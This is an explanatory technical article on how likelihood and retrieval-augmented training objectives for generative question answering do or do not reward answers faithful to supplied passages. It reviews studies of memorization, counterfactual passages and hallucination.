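# Training objectives for generative question answering and whether they reward faithful answers

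## Questions, evidence and what counts as a faithful answer

In generative question answering, a language model composes its own answer to a question rather than selecting a passage from an existing document. Chat assistants and AI search tools work this way. They often receive documents along with the question, and their users generally expect the answer to follow from those documents. Developers usually train such a model on questions paired with predetermined answers, raising the probability that the model gives to those answers. The objective has no term for whether the documents support those answers. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made the same point about models that summarise news articles, writing in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this kind of training "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

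A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and any accompanying text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software adds one token to the text, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. Each step computes P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. If asked who wrote *The Sun Also Rises*, a model may put most of its probability on "Ernest", and then nearly all of it on "Hemingway". Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which training increases. The procedure doesn't record whether a token was probable because of a sentence in the input or because of something the model learned in training.

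### Where an answer can come from

Extractive question answering avoids this ambiguity. The model receives a passage and selects a span, meaning an unbroken run of words, as its answer. It can select the wrong span, but it cannot output a word that the passage lacks. The standard dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity" in a paragraph about the weather.

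SQuAD includes the right paragraph with each question, which a real user can seldom provide. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) added a search step to find the relevant text. Its retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in some five million Wikipedia articles and returns five articles. A neural network, the reader, then scores each position in those articles as a possible start or end of the answer and outputs the best span. Later systems kept this retrieve-then-read design but replaced the extractive reader with a model that writes the answer.

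A model can also be trained to answer without documents. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained T5, a Google text-generating model with up to 11 billion parameters, to answer from the question alone. They called this closed-book question answering, by analogy with an exam taken from memory. An open-book system can consult documents, but a closed-book model can use only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its weights. The best version of T5 matched the expected answer on 35.2% of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, against 41.5% for the best open-book system in the comparison. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that an open-book system usually gives some indication of what it read, whereas theirs "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

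Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, joins a retriever to a generator. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, their retriever fetched the closest few chunks, and BART, a generator with 400 million parameters, wrote an answer from the question and those chunks. The system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions with a generator far smaller than the largest T5.

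A generator given passages can draw on the passages, on its weights, or on both. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, described "an ambiguous and opaque division of labour" between the two. Lewis and colleagues observed their system using both within a single sentence. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage mentioning the novel had the most influence on the first word, and after that no passage had more influence than another. BART could also finish the title without any passages. The system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly in cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while an extractive reader would have scored zero on those cases.

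Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check what a model could have memorised. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, avoided this problem by studying nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. They searched that text for the answers to benchmark questions. On Natural Questions items whose answers they found, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters matched the answer 19.6% of the time closed-book and 46.8% with a passage containing it. The same model scored 0.8% closed-book on items whose answers they did not find. Even when given the right passage, the models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in pretraining. Some benchmarks now test recall and grounding separately, such as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which has one test of factual recall from a model's weights and another of answers grounded in a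 supplied document.

### Correct, supported, or both

The passages that a model receives with a question are its *evidence*. The *reference answer* is the answer in the training data that the model learns to reproduce, and evaluators mark the model's output against answers of the same kind. An answer is *correct* if it is true or matches the reference. These two conditions usually agree, but when Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that automatic marking had rejected, they found that only 62% were actually wrong. One rejected answer gave the actress's full name where the reference was "Kate Mulgrew".

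An answer is *faithful* if the evidence supports every claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a set of passages P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to do a subtraction to confirm it. It is less clear whether three films' running times support the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, because the reader must already know which films make up the trilogy. The boundary between supported and unsupported statements is therefore not sharp, and it depends on what one assumes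 the listener knows.

Correctness and support are separate properties, and one example can show all four combinations. The question is "Which country did the United States declare war on in 1917?", with "Germany" as the reference answer. The passage, adapted from one that Longpre and colleagues use, contains a deliberate mistake:

> The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and on the Ottoman Empire that December.

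The December declaration was in fact against Austria-Hungary. The United States never declared war on the Ottomans.

| | The passage supports it | The passage does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Germany | Austria-Hungary |
| **False** | The Ottoman Empire | Japan |

"Germany" is correct and faithful. "Austria-Hungary" is true, but the passage doesn't support it, and a marker who compared it with the reference would count it wrong. Real systems also give true but unsupported answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) cites a GPT-3.5 response about where the band One Direction come from. The response was correct but only partly faithful, because it gave both London, which the supplied text supported, and Mullingar, which was true but didn't appear in that text.

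Researchers disagree about whether a model is at fault when it adds something true that isn't in its source. Adlakha and colleagues think a model should convey only what its documents state or imply. Maynez and colleagues accept background knowledge in a summary if it is true and improves the summary. One model they examined gave the year, 2016, of a London mayoral election that the article had left undated, and so did the human-written summary. But their own results support the stricter view. In their human evaluation, more than 90% of what the models had added from outside the article was wrong. Those models date from 2020, and newer ones know more, but a reader who has only the passage still can't tell which additions are true.

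The answer "The Ottoman Empire" is faithful to a bad source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the source's truth from their test and leave it to be assessed separately. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its claims with verbatim quotations from web pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, they warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Correcting this kind of error requires better documents, because training a model to read more carefully doesn't help.

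"Japan", an American ally in that war, fails on both counts. A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. A bare "I don't know" contains no claim about the war, so it doesn't fit in the table.

### Supported answers that come from memory

The table sorts answers by what they state, not by how the model produced them. Many models have the fact behind the answer "Germany" in their weights and would output it with the passage, without it, or with a passage about something else. The answer is then true and the evidence supports it, but the evidence had no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the German capital and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from memory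 and then attached a document that agreed.

Changing the passage can show whether a model's answer depends on it. Longpre and colleagues replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in their passage on the war and asked the question again. A model that relies on the passage would now answer "Taiwan", but in their illustration the model still answered "Germany". A passage edited in this way is called a *counterfactual passage*. It tests *evidence dependence*, the extent to which the answer would change if the evidence changed or went missing. An answer can depend on the evidence without being supported by it. For example, one of the summarisers that Maynez and colleagues studied clearly took Sadiq Khan's name from the article but called him a "former London mayor", when the article presented him as a likely candidate for mayor.

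Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory when the passages they are given also support the answer. They tested six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found a number or date that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the old value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. The share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. An automatic checker that compared claims with passages did no better than chance at identifying these cases.

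Those percentages depend on the edit. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. A model may well use a passage but not repeat an absurd date from it, so dependence on evidence is a matter of degree and varies with the change being tested. A model can also follow a passage that contradicts an answer it could produce without one. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values with no passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases.

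Answering from memory makes no practical difference for a single question if the answer is true and a sound passage confirms it. But a model that does this will be wrong when the documents are newer than the training data, or when a company's records contradict older information on the web. People add retrieval to handle these situations.

Some researchers would not call the remembered "Germany" faithful, because they use the word in a second sense. In research on explaining models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and merely plausible if people find it convincing. Wallat and colleagues apply this distinction to citations, calling a citation "correct" when the document supports the statement and "faithful" only when the document also had a causal effect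 on the statement. Adlakha and colleagues use "faithful" for support alone. Menick and colleagues distinguish support from causation. They trained GopherCite to give supporting quotations but did not try to ensure that a quotation was the real reason for the claim. For open-ended tasks such as news writing, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), counts agreement with facts about the world as faithfulness, which this section calls correctness. From here on, a faithful answer is one that the evidence supports, wherever the model got it, unless the sentence makes the other sense explicit. Evidence dependence refers to whether the evidence had a causal effect on the answer.

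Training can act on these differences only through the scores it gives a model's outputs. If two answers get the same score, training has no basis for favouring one over the other, even if they fall under different cases in the table. For each training method, we therefore need to establish which of these cases receive different scores: a true answer that the evidence supports, a true answer that it doesn't support, a false answer that it supports, a false answer that it doesn't support, and a true, supported answer that the model would have given without reading the evidence.

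## What the likelihood objective rewards

In training, a model receives a question q, some evidence e and a reference answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The *likelihood objective* changes the model's weights so that the reference answer becomes more probable. The software does this by minimising a loss, which falls as that probability rises:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, e, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The likelihood loss is a sum with one term for each token of the reference answer. A token that the model predicts with probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining applies the same formula to ordinary text, and *supervised fine-tuning* later applies it to example answers.

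### One token at a time

Each term uses the earlier tokens of the reference, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the reference is "Germany, in April 1917" and the model's first choice would be "Japan". The first term reflects the low probability the model gives to "Germany". The second term then measures how well the model continues from "Germany", as if it had got the first token right. Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. It makes training fast because a modern network can compute all the terms in a single pass.

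The network's last step computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If a token's current probability is p, the derivative of the loss term with respect to its score is p − 1 for the reference token and p for any other. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the reference token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

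Take the question of which country the United States declared war on in 1917, with the passage that wrongly adds the Ottoman Empire. If each country were a single token, the pushes might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (the reference) | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Austria-Hungary (true, unsupported) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| The Ottoman Empire (false, supported) | 0.15 | −0.15 |
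| Japan (false, unsupported) | 0.05 | −0.05 |

"Austria-Hungary" gets the largest downward push, although it is true, because the model had given it more probability than the other two. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer, so it doesn't matter whether an answer is true or supported, or where the model got it. If one model takes "Germany" from the passage and another recalls it from training, and both give it probability 0.99, both have a loss of 0.01 nats.

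### What reading the evidence is worth

Reading can still lower the loss, because a model that uses the passage can often predict the reference better. Information theory sets a limit on the improvement. Averaged over the training distribution, the loss has two parts:

average loss = H(Y | Q, E) + D

The first part is an entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the reference answer given the question and the evidence. The second, D, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of answers in the data, and it is zero only when they match. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) derives this split by writing −log p(model) as log(p(data)/p(model)) − log p(data) and averaging each piece. Training can't change the entropy, so it can only make progress by reducing D.

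A model that ignores the evidence can't get below H(Y | Q). The most that reading can save is therefore

H(Y | Q) − H(Y | Q, E) = I(Y; E | Q),

which is the mutual information between answer and evidence, given the question. *xPRT* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a retrieval objective. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) writes the quantity as the average divergence between predictions made with and without the retrieved text. Evidence that leaves the best prediction unchanged is worth nothing under this loss.

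If the contracts in the training data specify notice periods of one, two, three or six months equally often, a model that answers "What is the notice period in this contract?" without using the contract can do no better than give each answer probability 0.25. Its loss is then log 4, or 1.39 nats, and reading the contract would eliminate all of it. The reference answer to the question about 1917 is always "Germany", so the question alone determines the answer, the mutual information is zero, and an ideal predictor would not need the passage.

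Real models lack many facts that an ideal predictor would have. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) allows for this by replacing entropy with the lowest average loss that any model in a given family can reach. The value of extra information is then how much it lowers that loss. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates this drop by training one model with the input and one without, then comparing their losses on new examples. For question answering, one model would receive the question with its passages, and the other would receive only the question.

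For a particular model and question, the saving is log p(y | q, e) − log p(y | q). If the model already gives the right answer probability 0.90 from memory and the passage raises this to 0.99, reading saves about 0.1 nats. If the model gives an unfamiliar answer probability 0.01 and the passage raises it to 0.99, reading saves about 4.6 nats, or 48 times as much. In a training set with 900 questions of the first kind and 100 of the second, the hundred unfamiliar answers account for 84% of the total saving. (When the passage doesn't contain the unfamiliar answer, the same strong push trains the model to state something it has no basis for.)

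Training therefore rewards reading the passage mainly when the model can't answer from memory. A model can get nearly all of the benefit by using the passage for unfamiliar questions and answering the rest from memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly observes that whether an example requires the context depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The same training set may thus reward reading strongly in a small model but only weakly in a larger one that has stored more of the answers.

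However, the possible saving doesn't determine what a model will learn. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) pretrained models on artificial tasks, such as flipping 0s and 1s, with worked examples in the context. At test time, the examples in some contexts consistently followed a wrong rule. When copying the pattern was easier than storing the rule in the weights, longer training contexts made models depend more on the examples. So a model may come to rely on context for something it could have stored in its weights.

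A passage can share mutual information with an answer without supporting it. If the question is which country the United States declared war on in 1917, a passage about German submarine attacks on American ships that year makes "Germany" a better guess, and so lowers the loss, even if it never mentions a declaration of war.

### When likelihood training produces faithful answers

Under two conditions, the likelihood objective does reward faithful answers, and it needs no extra term to do so.

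Likelihood training rewards faithful answers when the evidence supports every reference answer in the training data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so a model at the minimum gives unsupported answers zero probability. A model near the minimum gives them very little, because any probability it puts on them is taken from supported answers. If its average loss is D nats above the minimum, at most a fraction 1 − e⁻ᴰ of the answers it samples can be unsupported. A gap of 0.02 nats allows at most 2%.

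The second condition is that the model can't guess the reference without the passage. Otherwise a model that answers from memory can reach the same minimum, because its memory matches the passages throughout the training data. When the same question appears with different passages and different answers, as with the contracts, a model that ignores the passage can't reach the minimum, so the objective rewards evidence dependence as well as faithfulness.

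This is a good argument for choosing training data carefully. But its guarantee covers only questions and passages like those in training, and assumes the model gets close to the minimum. Real training sets also often break the first condition.

### Unsupported and false references

Reference answers often include details that aren't in the source. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) reports a check of 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines from news text, in which 35% required facts missing from the text. One article reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and its headline added "Thursday".

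A model trained to maximize likelihood has to give some probability to the unsupported details in its reference answers, because the loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose that one reference in twenty adds an unsupported date. The loss is lowest when the model gives these dates 5% of its probability, and it then produces them in 5% of its sampled answers. If the model cuts their share to 0.01%, its average loss rises by 0.26 nats per example. That is more than twice as much as it could reduce the loss by using a passage to raise the probability of an answer it already gave 0.90.

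Choosing the most probable output can remove rare additions like these, but it doesn't always work. Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data that form two separate clusters, one valid and one invalid. The best fit under this loss peaks between the clusters, where there are few data points, so even the most probable output is poor.

Pang and He (2021), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, describe the problem as one of recall and precision. Likelihood training requires a model to give probability to everything people wrote (recall), whereas users want each output to be good (precision). Their method gives less weight to reference tokens to which the model assigns low probability. When they tested it on writing questions about a passage, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference, rose from 14.23 to 16.10. Perplexity, which measures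 how poorly a model predicts the references, rose from 29 to 158, so the model became far worse by the likelihood measure even though its outputs matched the references better.

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, *loss truncation*, removes suspect references during training. In their sample, headlines with facts not in the source had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for supported ones. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts. The method first trains on all the data, then tracks recent losses and skips the examples with the highest. On Gigaword it skipped 60%. To generate headlines, they also sampled several candidates and chose from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowdworkers rated these headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for those from an ordinarily trained model using beam search, a standard way of finding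 a probable output. Because the method changed both the training and the choice of outputs, this comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed.

High loss also doesn't always mean that the passage fails to support the answer. An obscure answer can have a high loss even when the passage states it, and skipping it would remove one of the examples where reading the passage helps most. Training on all the data first reduces this risk, since a model that has learned to use the passage will give such answers a lower loss. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) found that loss truncation also discarded long examples from a story-writing dataset, and the average output length fell from 511 to 384. The paper's alternative reduces the weight of individual tokens and keeps every example.

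Reference answers can also be false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has high likelihood on the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, and tested models on them without providing any documents. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

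Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding ones that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which would lower its score whatever the cause of its errors. But larger models also did worse in another family that was not used for the selection. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both results suggest that the models were repeating misconceptions from their training text. These models are old, but training still rewards a falsehood wherever the training text repeats it. If a passage also states the falsehood, the false answer is faithful to the passage, and training rewards it just as it would a true one.

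### Names, dates and function words

The loss gives every token the same weight. In the reference answer "The United States declared war on Germany", a probability of 0.5 on "Germany" adds 0.69 nats to the loss and reflects uncertainty about a fact. A probability of 0.5 on "The" adds the same amount, though the model may only have been undecided between this wording and "America declared war on Germany". Most tokens in a long answer are matters of grammar and phrasing, so the loss can fall considerably while names and numbers remain unreliable.

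In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that common, easy tokens use up the training signal before the model learns the rare ones that matter. The gradient limits this effect, because once the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the upward push on its score is only 0.01. Easy tokens can therefore dominate early in training, or because there are so many of them, but each one contributes little to the gradient once the model has learned it.

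One remedy is to multiply each token's loss by a weight. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) gives extra weight to names and other entities when training a model to recall the facts behind an answer. This directs training towards the tokens that models most often invent. But the weighted loss still doesn't measure whether the reference is supported, and if the reference contains an unsupported name, the extra weight pushes the model harder towards it.

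### Continuing from its own text

With teacher forcing, a model always continues from reference text during training. In use, it continues from its own output, which may already contain a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. It could harm faithfulness because a model that has written one unsupported claim may build on it and rely less on the evidence.

Some evidence of this comes from translation. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) reports tests of German–English models that were trained on medical text and then used on other material, including legal texts and subtitles. Between 33% and 35% of the translations of this other material were hallucinations, meaning fluent text unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% on medical text. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as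 "Do not pass it".

They also compared the probabilities that a model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. It clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens, and after that it gave both about the same probability. Once a translation had started badly, then, the source did little to correct it. To reduce the problem, Wang and Sennrich continued training with an objective that scores translations sampled from the model itself:

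R = Σ p(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is the source sentence, ŷ is a sampled translation, and Δ measures how much ŷ differs from the reference y. This lowered the hallucination rate from 33% to 26% for the better of the two models. Exposure bias therefore seems to explain part of the problem, though most of the hallucinations remained.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case in which the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. Roughly, this is because each token gives the model a chance to go wrong, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. With a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, the worst case is about five bad tokens in an answer of 100 and almost none in an answer of three. Short factual answers are therefore much less exposed to this problem than long explanations.

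The measured effects vary. Pang and He found that people gave lower ratings to a likelihood-trained model's longer questions, although the model's loss on reference text stayed level as length increased. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) also measured a gap that widened with length in models that handle images and text. But *S²LMR* (2026), which trains a model to pick passages from long documents step by step, got worse results on long documents when it trained on the model's own predicted steps. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable effect for audio but cited earlier evidence that the effect on text may be small.

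A model that fitted its training data perfectly would have no exposure bias on similar inputs, because its own text would follow the same distribution as the references. Exposure bias should therefore be worst for long answers on unfamiliar subjects, which is consistent with Wang and Sennrich's results.

### Giving credit to retrieved passages

A retrieval system has to find its own evidence, and training data seldom identify the right passage. Lewis and colleagues trained their retriever and generator together using only questions and reference answers. The retriever gives each passage z a probability p(z | q), and the generator computes the probability of the reference answer with each passage in turn. The loss uses the weighted average, or *marginal likelihood*:

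L = −log Σ p(z | q) p(y | q, z), summed over the retrieved passages

A second version takes the average separately at each token, so that different passages can contribute to different parts of the answer.

Training raises a passage's retrieval score if the reference is more probable with that passage than it is on average. Specifically, the push equals the passage's share of the sum minus its current retrieval probability. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021) describes the retriever as learning to favour passages "that contribute to generating the correct tokens". A passage can do that without supporting the answer, as in this invented example where the reference is "Germany":

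| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of "Germany" | Share of the sum | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the declaration of war on Germany | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| Describes German submarine attacks in 1917 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| Describes a cricket match | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

The submarine passage doesn't answer the question, yet training raises its retrieval score twice as much as that of the passage that does, because the retriever already ranked it higher. If the generator gave the answer a probability of 0.99 with every passage, training would leave all the retrieval scores unchanged and the retriever would learn nothing.

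In early experiments on tasks such as story generation, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever began returning the same documents for every input, and the generator learned to ignore them. They suggested this may have happened because such tasks depend less on facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker signal.

The method worked better for factual questions. The system matched 44.0% of the answers in the Natural Questions development set, compared with 41.2% when Lewis and colleagues kept the retriever fixed. The generator also came to depend on the retrieved passages. They asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 holders when it used the 2016 version of Wikipedia, but 12% of them when it used the 2018 version.

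The training data still included reference answers that no retrieved passage could support. For MS MARCO, a set of questions from a search engine, Lewis and colleagues discarded the supplied web pages and retrieved only from Wikipedia. One question asks about the weather in Volcano, California. For such questions, the marginal likelihood rewards any passage or memorized information that makes the reference answer more probable.

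*Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further conflict in this objective. The generator has to show which passage matches the reference by giving the reference a lower probability when it receives other passages. It also has to learn to use any relevant passage it receives. These aims conflict when several passages would lead to good but different answers. For example, if someone asks about pasta and the reference reply is about bucatini, training pushes the generator to write about bucatini even when it receives a relevant passage about a sardine dish, and so to disregard that passage.

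Hindsight adds a second retriever, the guide, which sees the reference answer during training. The system maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(y | q) ≥ E[log p(y | q, z)] − KL(G ‖ R)

The first term averages over passages from the guide's distribution G, so the generator mostly trains on passages that fit the reference. The second term pulls the ordinary retriever's distribution, R, towards G. When the system is in use, it has no reference and runs only the ordinary retriever, so training gradually mixes in more of that retriever's passages to prepare the generator.

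Paranjape and colleagues tested Hindsight on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The passage the speaker used appeared among the retriever's top ten 63.9% of the time, up from 52.8% with the marginal likelihood. A score for how many distinctive words the reply shared with the top passage rose from 17.46 to 20.78. On MS MARCO, both measures rose by only about one point. The conflict is weaker there because a factual question usually has one answer, and the marginal likelihood already identifies passages that fit it fairly well.

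An answer can share words with a passage without being supported by it, and Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of a passage "does not guarantee correctness". They also say that a question-answering model should disregard a passage that lacks the answer, which is harder for a model trained to rely on its passages. The guide scores passages only by how well they fit the reference. If no passage supports the reference, the guide can only select the closest match, and the generator learns to add the unsupported part itself.

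## Whether likelihood-trained models use the passages they are given

The likelihood loss doesn't show whether a model's answer came from the passage or was memorized in training, so researchers change the passages after training and ask the same questions again. Some models made almost no use of their passages, while others copied from them nearly every time. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the passages helped each model predict its training answers.

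### Random passages in place of relevant ones

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system built for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A retriever fetched seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a generator with 486 million parameters learned to reproduce the reference answer from the question and the passages. The system ranked first on the public leaderboard. The researchers then reran it with random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the retrieved passages.

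The answers were about as good as before. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, fell from 24.42 to 24.20. Volunteers compared pairs of answers without knowing which passages the model had been given. Across two settings for how the model samples its words, they preferred the answer generated with retrieved passages 130 times and the answer generated with random ones 127 times, with 105 ties.

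The wording of the answers also suggests that the system made little use of the passages. In its normal answers, 34.4% of the nouns, names and numbers appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question. When the system was given random passages instead, 31.7% still did, although it had never seen the retrieved passages. So most of the overlap came from writing about the same topic. When asked why almost all boats are white, the system made some more sensible statements but also wrote that many boats have an "airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat.

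ROUGE-L alone would be poor evidence for this conclusion. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0. The longest human answer scored 21.2 against the other human answers, below the system's score, even though people preferred the human answers to the system's by 68% to 14%. The volunteers' judgments are better evidence, but most of the volunteers were computer science students who found it hard to judge whether answers on unfamiliar subjects were correct, so they could have missed some differences in accuracy.

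The passages had also done little to lower the loss. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 18.1 without retrieval and 17.8 with it. Retrieval therefore lowered the loss by ln(18.1/17.8), or about 0.017 nats per token, out of about 2.9. Over a 200-token answer this adds up to 3.3 nats, which isn't trivial, but a passage can lower the loss that much by making the right topic words more likely, even if the model takes no claims from it.

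Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model had already seen versions of most of the questions in training. They took 300 validation questions, found the seven most similar training questions for each, and asked crowdworkers to compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. The other explanation is that the reference answers had little to do with the retrieved passages. Reddit users wrote the answers without seeing those passages, and only 28.8% of the answers' nouns, names and numbers appeared in the passages but not in the question, compared with 15.1% for random passages.

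The mismatch between references and passages seems the more general explanation, because it would discourage the model from using the passages even on new questions. The system's ROUGE-L was no higher on questions with a paraphrase in the training set (24.3) than on those without one (24.8), though only 53 questions lacked one and the measure is crude. Poor retrieval may also have contributed. The top retrieved passage matched the annotators' choice on only about one test question in ten. The model made little use of the annotated passage even when the retriever found it, but by then it had learned from passages that were usually unhelpful.

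### Passages that state a different answer

A model given a random passage can reasonably fall back on memory, because the passage gives it nothing to answer from. Counterfactual passages are a stricter test because they contain an answer that differs from the one the model remembers. Longpre and colleagues, whose edited passage about Taiwan appeared earlier, made such passages automatically by replacing each answer with another of the same type (a person with a person, a date with a date). They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

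The model can now give the original answer, the substitute, or something else. If these happen with frequencies p(original), p(substitute) and p(other), the *memorization ratio* is

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

In one of their results for T5 models fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47%. The memorization ratio is therefore 17/64, or 27%, which leaves out the 36% of cases in which the model gave neither answer. When the researchers read 40 of these, they found that almost half were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, in one edited passage "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird". A low memorization ratio therefore doesn't show that a model reliably answers from the passage.

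The editing itself causes some of these failures. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same person or thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model's answer matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were versions of the original answer that the strict marking had missed, but others were wrong. Human graders picked out the substituted answer in 82% of the edited passages and the original answer in 91% of the unedited ones, so a few edited passages were confusing for people too.

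Most of the answers the model had memorized came from fine-tuning. The ratio was 29.5% on training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The model had apparently memorized answers while learning the task and reused them on familiar questions.

Larger models relied on memory more. On training questions and others with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. This fits the earlier point that a model gains less by reading if it has stored more of the answers. But a larger model doesn't always rely on memory more. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters answered from memory more often than one with 14 billion.

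The quality of retrieval during training also mattered. Longpre and colleagues trained separate models on the retriever's top-ranked passage for each question, its second-ranked passage, and so on. Models whose training passages contained the answer less often had higher memorization ratios at test time, even though every test passage contained an answer. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought the ratio close to its minimum. When answers are often missing from the training passages, a model learns to rely less on passages.

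### Many passages instead of one

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test, replacing the answer in every passage that mentioned it. They found that models seldom answered from memory. They mainly studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that encodes up to 100 passages separately and then draws on all of them together as it writes.

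| Passages per question | Natural Questions: answer in passages | Natural Questions: memorization ratio | TriviaQA: answer in passages | TriviaQA: memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 81.7% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 2.1% | 87.2% | 10.6% |
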